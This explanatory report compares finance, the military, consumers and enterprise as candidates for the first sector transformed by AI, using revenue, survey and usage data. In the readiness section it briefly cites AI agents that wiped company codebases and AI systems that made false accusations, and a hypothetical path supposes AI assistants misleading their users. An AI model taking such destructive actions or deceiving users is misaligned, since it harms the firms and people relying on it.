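# Which Sector Gets Transformative AI First: Finance, the Military, Consumers or Business

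## What the question asks and why the order matters

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Most forecasts concern when it will arrive. A separate question is where it will take hold first: in finance, in the military, among consumers, or in the ordinary work of businesses. As of December 2026, that question is still open. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part arises because people use the same terms differently, so the terms need careful definition.

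### Basic terms

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a lot to judgement and added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists on a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the same cost as people. Or an AI technology, such as autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition. The wage version is the easiest to picture and serves well as the standard example.

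Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the short definition, the bare comparison with those two revolutions, misunderstood it. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that writers applied the word "transformative" to changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, such as warfare, in a way that is practically irreversible, and they compare it to nuclear weapons. Plain "transformative" AI does the same across most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did, and this is the level that matches Karnofsky's definition.

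The levels of transformation matter when comparing sectors. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt that they led, at least directly, to any broader transformation. Steam power did lead to one. So a forecaster who sees AI irreversibly change warfare has seen narrow transformation, and still has to ask whether it will lead to broader change.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to routine use. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell, explaining the work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writes that creating the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and diffusion comes only when law firms widely adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that people keep mistaking deployment for diffusion. Almost a year after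 ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from the end of 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that needs other changes before it delivers its benefits. Baily and colleagues identify such a technology by its wide adoption, the further inventions it leads to, and continual improvement in the core technology. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI has all three traits. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reaches a similar conclusion and warns that the productivity gains may not arrive at once.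 If they are right, sectors are harder to rank, because a general-purpose technology tends to enter many of them at around the same time.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction between them. Baily and colleagues mention Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer gives it a job such as debugging, and it reads and changes the files instead of suggesting single lines. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for groups of co-ordinated agents working over longer periods, but this distinction matters little when comparing sectors. Risk may matter, because mistakes are far more serious in some lines of work than in others, and the companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of agents as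 a leading bottleneck to their adoption.

### The four sectors and where they overlap

Finance here means trading and investment. The military means fighting, plus the intelligence and command work behind it. Consumers are people using AI for their own purposes, outside paid work. Enterprise means paid work inside firms and the same kind of office work in public bodies.

The four sectors often overlap, but sorting each use by the work the AI does, regardless of who employs the user, settles most cases. A bank's trading desk counts as finance, while its back office and an army's payroll software count as enterprise.

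The rule can greatly change which sector appears to be ahead, as the Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, shows. It opened in December 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, put its AI users at 1.5 million in May 2026, up from about 80,000 a year before. By September, the platform had passed 2 million users in a single week, Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is very fast for a workforce of about 3 million, and could make the military look ahead of every other sector.

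But most of this is probably office work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, quotes no official breakdown of use, but cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who says the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine, document-heavy tasks in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026), calls GenAI.mil the department's official "enterprise" platform, though that label alone proves little, since officials often use the word to mean "organisation-wide". Michael also separates enterprise operations from intelligence and from warfighting. Under the rule, only intelligence and warfighting count as military, and we can infer very little about either from the 2 million users.

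Some cases are still hard to classify. Logistics software that restocks a depot is enterprise, while software that routes ammunition to a unit in combat seems military, and the same program might do both. If a consumer lets an AI agent trade shares from a phone, the trades count as finance under the rule, but the same person's request for help with a household budget does not. A few arbitrary decisions like these are acceptable as long as they stay the same from one forecast to the next.

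The list mixes four different sorts of category. Finance is an industry, the military is a state customer, consumers are a kind of user, and enterprise is a kind of purchase. Official statistics avoid this problem by classifying institutions. In a draft chapter on national accounts, the UN Statistics Division groups them into non-financial corporations, financial corporations, general government, households, and non-profit bodies serving households. A bank's trading desk and payroll therefore fall in the same category. This scheme is more consistent, but it would also group a hedge fund's trading system with an insurer's claims department, and the two may well change at very different times for different reasons.

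The uneven list still has two drawbacks. Enterprise is so much larger than trading that it will lead on almost any count of users or money, so comparing totals would settle the question before anyone looked at the evidence. The list also does not separately include AI research inside the laboratories, which is another candidate for going first.

### Why the order might matter

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the fullest explanation of why it matters which sector changes first, even if all of them change in the end. The paper, also published in Forethought's newsletter as *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, argues that early changes alter the conditions for later ones by affecting who holds power, which tools people have, and how people think about AI. Somebody preparing for the later changes would therefore want to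 know what comes before them.

A recent dispute already shows the point about power on a small scale. Anthropic tried to get the Pentagon to agree not to use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. In February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would designate it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued, and in late August a judge ruled that the department had acted unlawfully. A government and a developer were disputing who sets the terms of military use well before AI had transformed the military, and the outcome will be the starting point for later arrangements.

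Forethought illustrates the argument with three hypothetical paths.

On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, then arrives in a world much like the present one, with the same institutions in charge. People would prepare mainly by automating safety research, and perhaps by arranging a co-ordinated slowdown. Preparing for other changes can wait, because people will have superintelligent help when they face them.

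On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth across many industries. People learn by trial and error how to handle agents of roughly human ability. Some become enormously rich and many lose their jobs. Research speeds up but still needs humans, and the intelligence explosion comes later. By then AI is a major political issue, and different groups may hold power. Plans that depend on strong political will are then more realistic, though governments may fail to keep up with private companies. Forethought wants contingency plans for that.

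On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and co-ordinate. It works in the background, more like infrastructure than a tool, and increasingly determines what people see and trust. If this goes well, those who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale co-ordination may become possible. If it goes badly, many people's own assistants mislead them.

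These paths only partly match the four sectors. The turbocharged economy is close to enterprise going first. Epistemics first most resembles the consumer case, though it could start in a ministry or a board of directors. The silent path matches none of the four. No path corresponds to finance or the military, although Forethought's longer list of possible early changes includes more centralised control of armed forces. That list sorts changes by type (economic, scientific, epistemic and so on), whereas sectors describe where AI is used. Forethought's argument for caring about order still applies to sectors, though its examples apply only in part.

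### Judging the sequence

Forethought suggests five factors for working out what comes early. They are general, but each turns into a usable question about a sector:

- Technical requirements: which abilities does the change need, and is there a shorter route to it than the obvious one?
- Attention and investment: who is already pushing, and who might push back? The Pentagon, for example, awarded four AI developers contracts, those for OpenAI and SpaceXAI worth up to $200 million each.
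- Time to transformation: once the technology works, how long do refinement, deployment and adoption take?
- Comparison: does one technology make another likely? An agent that can repair a company's software can probably do some of its other computer work.
- Deliberate effort: is anyone trying to change the order? Hegseth's December 2025 memo told every member of the department to build AI into their work immediately.

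Deliberate effort matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Forethought thinks the order may be quite malleable, and would like people to speed up the changes that make later ones safer. If so, predicting the order partly means predicting what governments, investors and funders will decide, and the prediction could influence their decisions.

Forethought is more confident that the order of transformations matters than in its tentative guess that changes in how people reason and decide come early. It adds that the earliest change is not necessarily the one to work on, since small transformations tend to come before big ones. Most important for this report, it accepts that these changes will rarely be discrete events. Several will build up side by side at different speeds, so an order only makes sense if one picks a threshold for each and asks when it is crossed. Forethought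 also points out that people are bad at predicting technology. In 1991, even an optimistic case for hypertext publishing, the idea behind the web, held that matching the readership of serious books would be hard.

### The case for looking only at AGI

Some people think the question of which sector comes first is a distraction, because if AGI comes quickly and changes everything, it hardly matters whether traders or shoppers had slightly better software the year before. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal welfare advocates, argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the future radically strange, with no plausible middle ground. The economists' *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* is more measured, but it also ties the subject to systems that match humans in virtually all domains, and notes that some leaders of AI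 companies expect such systems in under five years.

Forethought identifies two arguments behind this view. The first is that progress to AGI may be too fast for anything else to develop and spread first. Forethought replies that present systems already look close to ones that could cause large changes, that technology rarely advances in great jumps, and that adoption can be sudden once quality passes some level. The second is that few people would be preparing for a silent explosion, so each of them could do more good. Forethought replies that the other paths offer opportunities to do good too, and that in practice nobody seems very well placed to help on the silent one, though it calls this last point a subjective judgement.

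The reply on speed is good but not decisive. It is sensible to start by assuming that technology rarely jumps, but we can infer little about AI in particular from that, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open the possibility that radical change could arrive without smaller changes as warning. Forethought's examples of fast adoption are smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation, which went from niche to widespread in less than a decade. That is fast by historical standards but possibly too slow if AGI is five years away. Forethought's better evidence is that about a billion people were using chatbots every week roughly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and that some technologies need few direct users, such as the satellite data used in weather forecasts.

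Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the AGI-only view. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when laboratories develop it, and that its effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly. The dispute therefore depends on how quickly AGI arrives and how quickly AI spreads through the economy. If AGI arrives before any sector has had time to reorganise around AI, the order in which sectors are transformed is nearly meaningless. If diffusion takes years longer, the order could matter a great deal. Nobody has shown which will happen, so a careful forecaster should assign some probability to the question having no useful answer.

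### The steps of a forecast

Someone who still wants to forecast the order can go about it as follows.

1. Fix a measure of "first", with a threshold, before looking at who is ahead.
2. Estimate how ready each sector is, using factors like Forethought's and applying the overlap rule to every figure.
3. Check that estimate against the way earlier technologies spread.
4. Take each sector in turn, suppose that it leads, and work through what follows for markets, geopolitics, culture and labour.
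5. Test for spillovers, the effects that AI use in one sector has on another. If they are strong and quick, the sectors may change together and the ranking loses its meaning.
6. Write the forecast down as probabilities, say what evidence would change them, and revise them when it arrives.

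## Decide what counts as first

Two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which sector is ahead if one counts users and the other counts money. They can avoid this by defining "first" before they look at the figures.

### Five possible finishing lines

- Capability: an AI system can do a typical job in the sector about as well as the people who do it now, at a price somebody would pay. A convincing test is enough.
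- First real use: somebody relies on the system and would lose something if it failed. One trading firm or one army unit is enough.
- Routine use: most of the people or firms in the sector use AI as a normal part of what they do, for example every week.
- Spending: the sector pays more for AI than any other.
- Outcomes: something that matters in the sector changes measurably, and AI is the likeliest cause. In enterprise this could be output per hour, in finance the way prices move, in the military the results of battles, and among consumers how people spend their time.

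Only the outcomes line matches the definition of transformative AI, which is about effects on society. The other lines are still useful because they are easier to observe and a sector will usually cross some of them earlier. But crossing one doesn't guarantee crossing the next, and spending depends heavily on the sector's initial size.

### Revenue

The most closely watched measure of spending is the run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. You and Bye (2026) track it for the research group Epoch AI in *An update on AI’s most important number*. The combined figure rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. You and Bye consider the explanation that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to set off a burst of buying, which could soon settle down.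 They also see hints of slowing within 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

Since then, OpenAI's growth has stalled. Its run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal story. Anthropic's newest figure is actual revenue, which rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Four times the third-quarter figure is about $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, although this combines a run rate with annualized quarterly revenue.

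Epoch AI's August estimate of $105 billion also looks about right when checked against actual revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) that the company brings in $10 billion a quarter. Four times both companies' combined quarterly revenue is about $108 billion.

You and Bye warn that the two companies count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part it receives from the platform. This makes Anthropic look bigger by comparison. The size of the effect can be estimated from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In 2025, cloud platforms brought in about $2.16 billion, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic paid them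 roughly $351 million in fees. Subtracting those fees would lower its revenue by about 8%. That is small next to the company's twelvefold growth, but it could matter in a close comparison. OpenAI's figure might need a larger upward correction, since it leaves out everything the platform keeps.

Investors made a much bigger mistake in the autumn. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that they took OpenAI's run rate in August to be $40 billion, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and arrived at about $70 billion. They overestimated because they used methods suited to Anthropic's way of counting, and the true figure was around $50 billion. The mistake put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, whose last reported run rate was $65 billion, when it was actually about $15 billion behind.

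Comparing sectors requires splitting this money between businesses and consumers. Friar put the business share of OpenAI's revenue at 40% and expected it to reach 50% by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Anthropic's business share is roughly 80%, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Applying these shares to the $118 billion gives about $75 billion to $80 billion a year from businesses and $40 billion to $45 billion from consumers. Businesses therefore spend a little under twice as much as consumers, though "businesses" here includes banks' trading desks and probably government customers.

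### What Anthropic's customers show

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on October 26. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that by the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 had brought in at least $1 million, and around 250 at least $10 million. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of existing customers who spent $100 on Anthropic's model Claude a year earlier would now spend roughly $900.

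Most of this revenue is consumption-based, meaning that customers pay according to how much they use the models. Reuters found that these payments came to about $3.8 billion in 2025, against $789 million from subscriptions. Consumption revenue is better evidence of real use, because a firm can buy subscriptions that its staff ignore, but it pays for consumption only when a person or program uses the model.

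Spending still doesn't show how widely AI use has spread. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so total revenue could grow quickly while most firms used AI very little. Some of the revenue is also hard to place in any of the four sectors. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers.

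### Users who pay nothing

Revenue is a poor measure of consumer use. Mediasat reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying ones, so about eleven in twelve pay nothing. OpenAI also earns money from advertising, but the $3 billion a year given in the Hindustan Times story comes to less than $3 per free user. If a free chatbot helps someone understand a medical letter, the benefit is consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay), which isn't counted in revenue.

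User counts can also mislead. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The December figure of 100 million combines the two groups, so the number of paying users rose by about 70% in ten months. Comparing that figure with the 50 million consumer subscribers alone would wrongly suggest that consumer subscriptions had doubled. Weekly and monthly counts are easy to confuse as well. PYMNTS gives 950 million users for Google's Gemini, but that is a monthly count, and a weekly count would be smaller.

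Many of these users are not acting as consumers either. More than 60% of American AI users say they use the tools for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and the overlap rule counts that use as enterprise. MediaPost also reports forecasts that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% will use Gemini and 5.4% will use Claude. Anthropic has the most revenue but is far behind on users, so neither number is a good proxy for the other.

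### Surveys of firms

Official surveys ask firms directly, which avoids some of these difficulties. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American firms were using AI as of May 3, 2026. The rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance and 39.7% in the information industry, which includes software and media. Neither rate had changed significantly since December. So financial firms are much more likely to use AI than American firms overall, but less likely than information firms.

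These percentages give a shop with three workers the same weight as a bank with 200,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, but the figure was 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used it. Depending on which firms a forecaster counts, enterprise could therefore have passed a 50% threshold already or still be years away from it.

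The wording of the question can make as much difference. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau asked firms until November 2025 whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and has since asked whether they use it in any business function. In late 2025, about 10% of firms reported using AI under the old wording, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. The new wording gave 18% almost at once. Most of the jump probably came from the change in wording, though on a single chart it would look like a surge in adoption.

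Surveys of workers give a slightly different order. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) compares five industries. Workers report the most use of generative AI in finance and professional services, and the fastest growth in manufacturing. Both kinds of survey can be right, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only one small job, and a worker may use AI without the employer knowing.

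### Pilots and small samples

The best public source on AI agents in finance is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The centre surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% reported using agents, but 29% were only piloting them and 23% had deployed them. The centre's director, Bryan Zhang, says in Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services* that agents have "crossed into the mainstream". That seems premature when more than half of the firms using agents were still trying them out, because a pilot costs little to start and can end without changing how anybody works.

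The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts as well. The centre recruited firms through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and firms chose whether to take part and rated their own progress. More than half were fintechs, newer financial companies built around technology, and 57% of the fintechs were using agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. The centre warns that firms with little interest in AI may be under-represented.

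A bigger problem for finance, in the sense of trading and investment, is that the survey also covers banking, insurance, payments and much else. Four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office, and those count as enterprise under the overlap rule. Only about 40% of firms used any AI for trading and portfolio work, and most of that use was still in pilots or development. Just 14% of firms said AI was transforming their organisation, and that was an opinion about strategy rather than a direct measurement.

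Surveys by companies that sell AI deserve more suspicion. The Cambridge report cites one by the chipmaker Nvidia, in which 42% of financial institutions were "using or assessing" agents but only 21% had put them into production. The larger number makes a better headline, but it includes institutions that were only assessing agents. Small samples also make these surveys less reliable. If a vendor surveys 60 executives and half of them say they use agents, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, even if the vendor chose the executives at random. If it chose them from its own customers, the margin of error doesn't account for the resulting bias.

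### Secrecy in defence and trading

Most public figures on military AI are about GenAI.mil, whose users are probably doing mostly office work. Much less is public about intelligence and combat, which matter more here. The US military has used the Maven targeting system in war, so AI has clearly passed the stage of first real use there. OpenAI also agreed in early 2026 to deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified systems, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. The agreement permits use, but we can't tell from it how many units use the models or for what.

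Military spending on AI is just as hard to interpret. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI is worth up to $200 million, less than 0.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue run rate. That suggests the military is a minor customer for chatbots, but armed forces also buy AI from defence contractors and build their own systems, and none of that spending appears in OpenAI's revenue.

Trading firms are secretive for a different reason. A trading method loses value once rivals copy it, so a fund with an excellent AI trader would want to keep quiet about it. The AI's gains would appear as trading profits, mixed in with luck and the results of everything else the fund does. In both sectors, a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nothing is happening. A forecaster should therefore allow for a wider range of possibilities in finance and the military than in the other two sectors, without assuming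 that secret systems must be very advanced.

### The four sectors compared

| Sector | Newest figures on use | Yearly spending | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | About 40% of financial firms use AI in trading and portfolio work, including pilots; 52% use agents for any purpose, of which 29 points are pilots (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance) | No separate figure | Keen firms are over-represented, and the best traders may stay silent |
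| Military | More than 2 million GenAI.mil users in a week of September 2026 | No yearly figure; contracts of up to $200 million for single developers | Most known use is office work |
| Consumers | More than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in December 2026 (Mediasat) | About $40–45 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic | Many users are working, and most pay nothing |
| Enterprise | 19.8% of US firms in May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau); an earlier figure weighted by employment is 32% (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | About $75–80 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic | One small use is enough to count a firm |

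The public evidence on capability is strongest for enterprise, because of software. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Anthropic is an unusual firm with an obvious interest in the result, but You and Bye's account of the revenue boom also points to coding agents. Outsiders can't tell whether a trading system or a weapon reached that level of capability earlier.

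Which sector first put AI to real use depends on what counts as AI. If older machine learning counts, finance has a good claim to being first. More than three-quarters of fintechs were piloting or using AI in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, although much of that may have been back-office work. If only chatbots and their successors count, consumers were probably first.

No sector has clearly reached majority routine use once office work and pilots are excluded. A count that carelessly included office work would put the military first, because GenAI.mil's users in one week came to about two-thirds of the Pentagon's workforce. Finance reaches a majority only if pilots count, with 52% of firms using agents. Among consumers, ChatGPT's weekly users are about 15% of the world's population, and even in the United States MediaPost's forecast for ChatGPT is well short of half of internet users. In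 business, daily use at work was still rare in the Gallup poll that Baily and colleagues cite.

Enterprise comes first on spending, but no sector has come first on outcomes yet. Individual firms report gains in profit and productivity, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output of $118 trillion. A calculation by You and Bye shows that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that within those six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will reshape the economy.

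For most purposes it makes sense to forecast routine use and outcomes separately. The question is about outcomes, but forecasts of routine use can be checked within a few years.

### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

If someone predicts that finance will be first without defining "first", almost any result could count as a success. A fund might announce an AI trader, a bank might automate its call centre, or a survey might find that most insurers are running pilots.

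The claim first needs an activity, and under the overlap rule that means trading and investment. Then it needs a finishing line. Routine use is a reasonable choice, with a threshold of half of all firms and no credit for pilots. "First" also implies a rival, and the fairest comparison uses the same survey and the same question for both sides. The Cambridge survey allows this, because it asks financial firms about trading and also about software development, which counts as enterprise. With a source and a date added, the claim becomes:

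> By December 31, 2028, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance will publish a new survey in which at least 50% of financial firms report full deployment of AI in trading and portfolio work, and fewer than 50% report it in software development.

The claim looks unlikely when stated this specifically, with a probability of probably less than a few percent. In the 2026 report, 42% of firms had already fully deployed AI in software development, while the figure for trading was about 40% even with pilots included. Trading would have to catch up before software development gained eight points.

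The forecaster should also decide in advance how to score the claim if the survey never appears. The centre's previous report on AI came out in 2020, so there may well be no new one by 2028. The fairest rule is to count the claim as neither right nor wrong in that case. The Census Bureau publishes far more often and would be a more dependable source, but its data cover finance and insurance as a whole, so they would mostly measure office work.

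Someone who expects finance to be first might mean that a handful of funds will use AI to earn a large share of all trading profits, rather than that most firms will use it. That is a reasonable claim, but it needs its own threshold and its own source, such as a regulator's estimate of how much trading AI agents carry out. A comparable source may not exist for the military. Without a public count of AI use in combat and intelligence units, nobody can settle a claim that the military will reach routine use first, so a forecaster who makes one should say what other evidence would count.

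## Estimate how ready each sector is

User counts and revenue show where AI is already in use. To forecast which sector will move next, we also need to know what is pushing each one towards AI and what is holding it back.

### Five groups of factors

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios and governance, offers a checklist for estimating a sector's readiness. *Decoding AI Diffusion* (Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng, 2025) looks at how earlier digital technologies spread and sorts the factors that affect an industry's uptake of transformative AI into five groups. It also gives the direction of each factor's effect.

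- Technological readiness: good data, modern IT systems and a wide choice of suitable AI tools speed adoption. Dependence on other technologies, such as robots or sensors, slows it if those are immature.
- Workforce: skilled staff speed adoption. A cautious, hierarchical culture slows it, and so can strong unions, which may negotiate over job security and retraining.
- Investment: private funding, public funding and the industry's own spending on AI all speed adoption.
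- Markets and competition: fierce rivalry and growing demand speed adoption. So do worker shortages and rising wages, because they make automation more attractive.
- Regulation: costly existing rules, strict or unclear enforcement and new AI laws mostly slow adoption.

These are more specific than Forethought's sequencing factors, which cover transformations of any kind. Combining them is the hard part, because Hodak and colleagues leave a weighted index to later research.

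### A leader and a laggard in the same industry

Hodak and colleagues apply the framework to two parts of finance. One is high-frequency trading, where firms buy and sell automatically within fractions of a second. These firms are already digital, spend heavily on AI, have plenty of specialists, and compete intensely. The main obstacle is that regulators may want explanations of what the trading algorithms do. Hodak and colleagues expect AI to automate most of the labour at these firms, leaving people to set strategy and oversee risk.

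Retail banks also spend on AI, and their customers want personalised digital services. But the banks are heavily regulated and have old IT systems, a cautious culture and fewer AI specialists. Hodak and colleagues expect AI to automate back-office tasks and assist advisers, and core banking systems to change slowly.

A single score for the whole financial industry would hide this difference. The overlap rule helps by counting most retail banking as enterprise, but trading and investment are still a mixed group. In an OECD survey of 450 Italian respondents, 70% of insurers and 59% of banks had deployed AI, compared with 31% of financial market firms. The survey counted any use of AI, and the most frequent purposes included data analysis and writing text, so it doesn't refute the case for high-frequency trading. But it does suggest that the fastest traders don't represent everyone else who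 invests money well.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), described earlier, gives the framework some support. In its survey, 47% of fintechs were at an advanced stage of adoption, compared with 30% of older institutions. The report identifies workforce preparedness and investment as key differences between the two groups.

### Three more factors

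Three other things matter a lot when an AI agent acts by itself: how easily someone can check its output, who bears the consequences of its mistakes, and how much a buyer will pay for scarce computing power.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow, but verification depends on scarce human experts. The paper models the cost of verification as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the true outcome appears and divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reveals a coding error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Catalini, Hui and Wu think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge them in seconds.

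Every trade ends in a profit or a loss, but any one profit could be luck. If a strategy's average yearly return equals the standard deviation of its yearly returns, it takes about four years of results for the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common test for ruling out luck. If the average is ten times the standard deviation, as it might be for a very good high-frequency strategy, two weeks is enough. High-frequency traders can therefore check an AI system much sooner than long-term investors can.

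Sectors differ in how much harm an AI error does and in who suffers it. A trading firm loses its own money first, though a bad enough mistake can hurt the whole market. When a weapon hits the wrong target, most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation that fired it. Consumers usually suffer the harm from a chatbot's bad advice themselves, and may never find out that the advice was bad. In business, errors can hurt the firm or other people. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, mention agents that wiped company codebases and AI systems that made false accusations. They also cite a Deloitte survey of companies already deploying AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

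Computing power is in short supply. The world spent about $360 billion on it for AI last year, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate in the Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*. Trading firms are keen buyers, and McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* describes them competing to have the most.

The best-documented example is Jane Street. It agreed to spend roughly $6 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Verdict's *Jane Street commits $6bn to CoreWeave AI cloud partnership*, and about $13 billion over five years with a rival, Crusoe, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026). The Crusoe deal alone averages $2.6 billion a year, or about 7% of last year's trading revenue, which was $39.6 billion according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*.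 Ron Minsky, the firm's co-head of technology, says a lack of computing power is still holding back many of its experiments. Meta is a larger bidder for that power, with a recent CoreWeave agreement that Verdict puts at around $21 billion.

### When to let an AI act unchecked

A simple rule shows how error costs affect adoption. Suppose an AI agent can take an action that succeeds with probability p. Success brings a gain V, failure brings a loss L, and running the agent costs c either way. The expected value of acting is pV − (1 − p)L − c. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act when this is positive, which means when

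> p > (L + c)/(V + L)

If V is 100, c is 10 and L is 50, the threshold is 60/150, or 40%, so the agent can fail more often than it succeeds and still be worth using. If L is 10,000 instead, the threshold for the same agent is 10,010/10,100, or about 99.1%.

In a firm's decision, L is the part of the loss that the firm expects to bear. If it expects to bear only 1% of a loss of 10,000, L is 100 and its threshold drops from 99.1% to 55%. Catalini and colleagues have a related worry, that a firm can rationally deploy agents nobody has verified while leaving the risk to everyone else. A sector can therefore adopt AI early either because it is good at avoiding mistakes or because other people bear the losses from them.

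Doing nothing often has a cost too. If waiting costs D, acting only has to be better than losing D, and the threshold becomes

> p > (L + c − D)/(V + L)

With L at 10,000 and D at 5,000, the reliability needed to act falls from 99.1% to about 49.6%. If D is greater than L + c, the agent should act however unreliable it is. D should include only losses beyond the missed gain, because V already covers the gain. For example, a trader who leaves an old price on display after news breaks will lose money to faster rivals, and a ship may be hit if its crew waits to be sure about an incoming missile. A faster rival raises D in both cases, so competition reduces caution in trading and war. Most office work can wait an hour with little loss.

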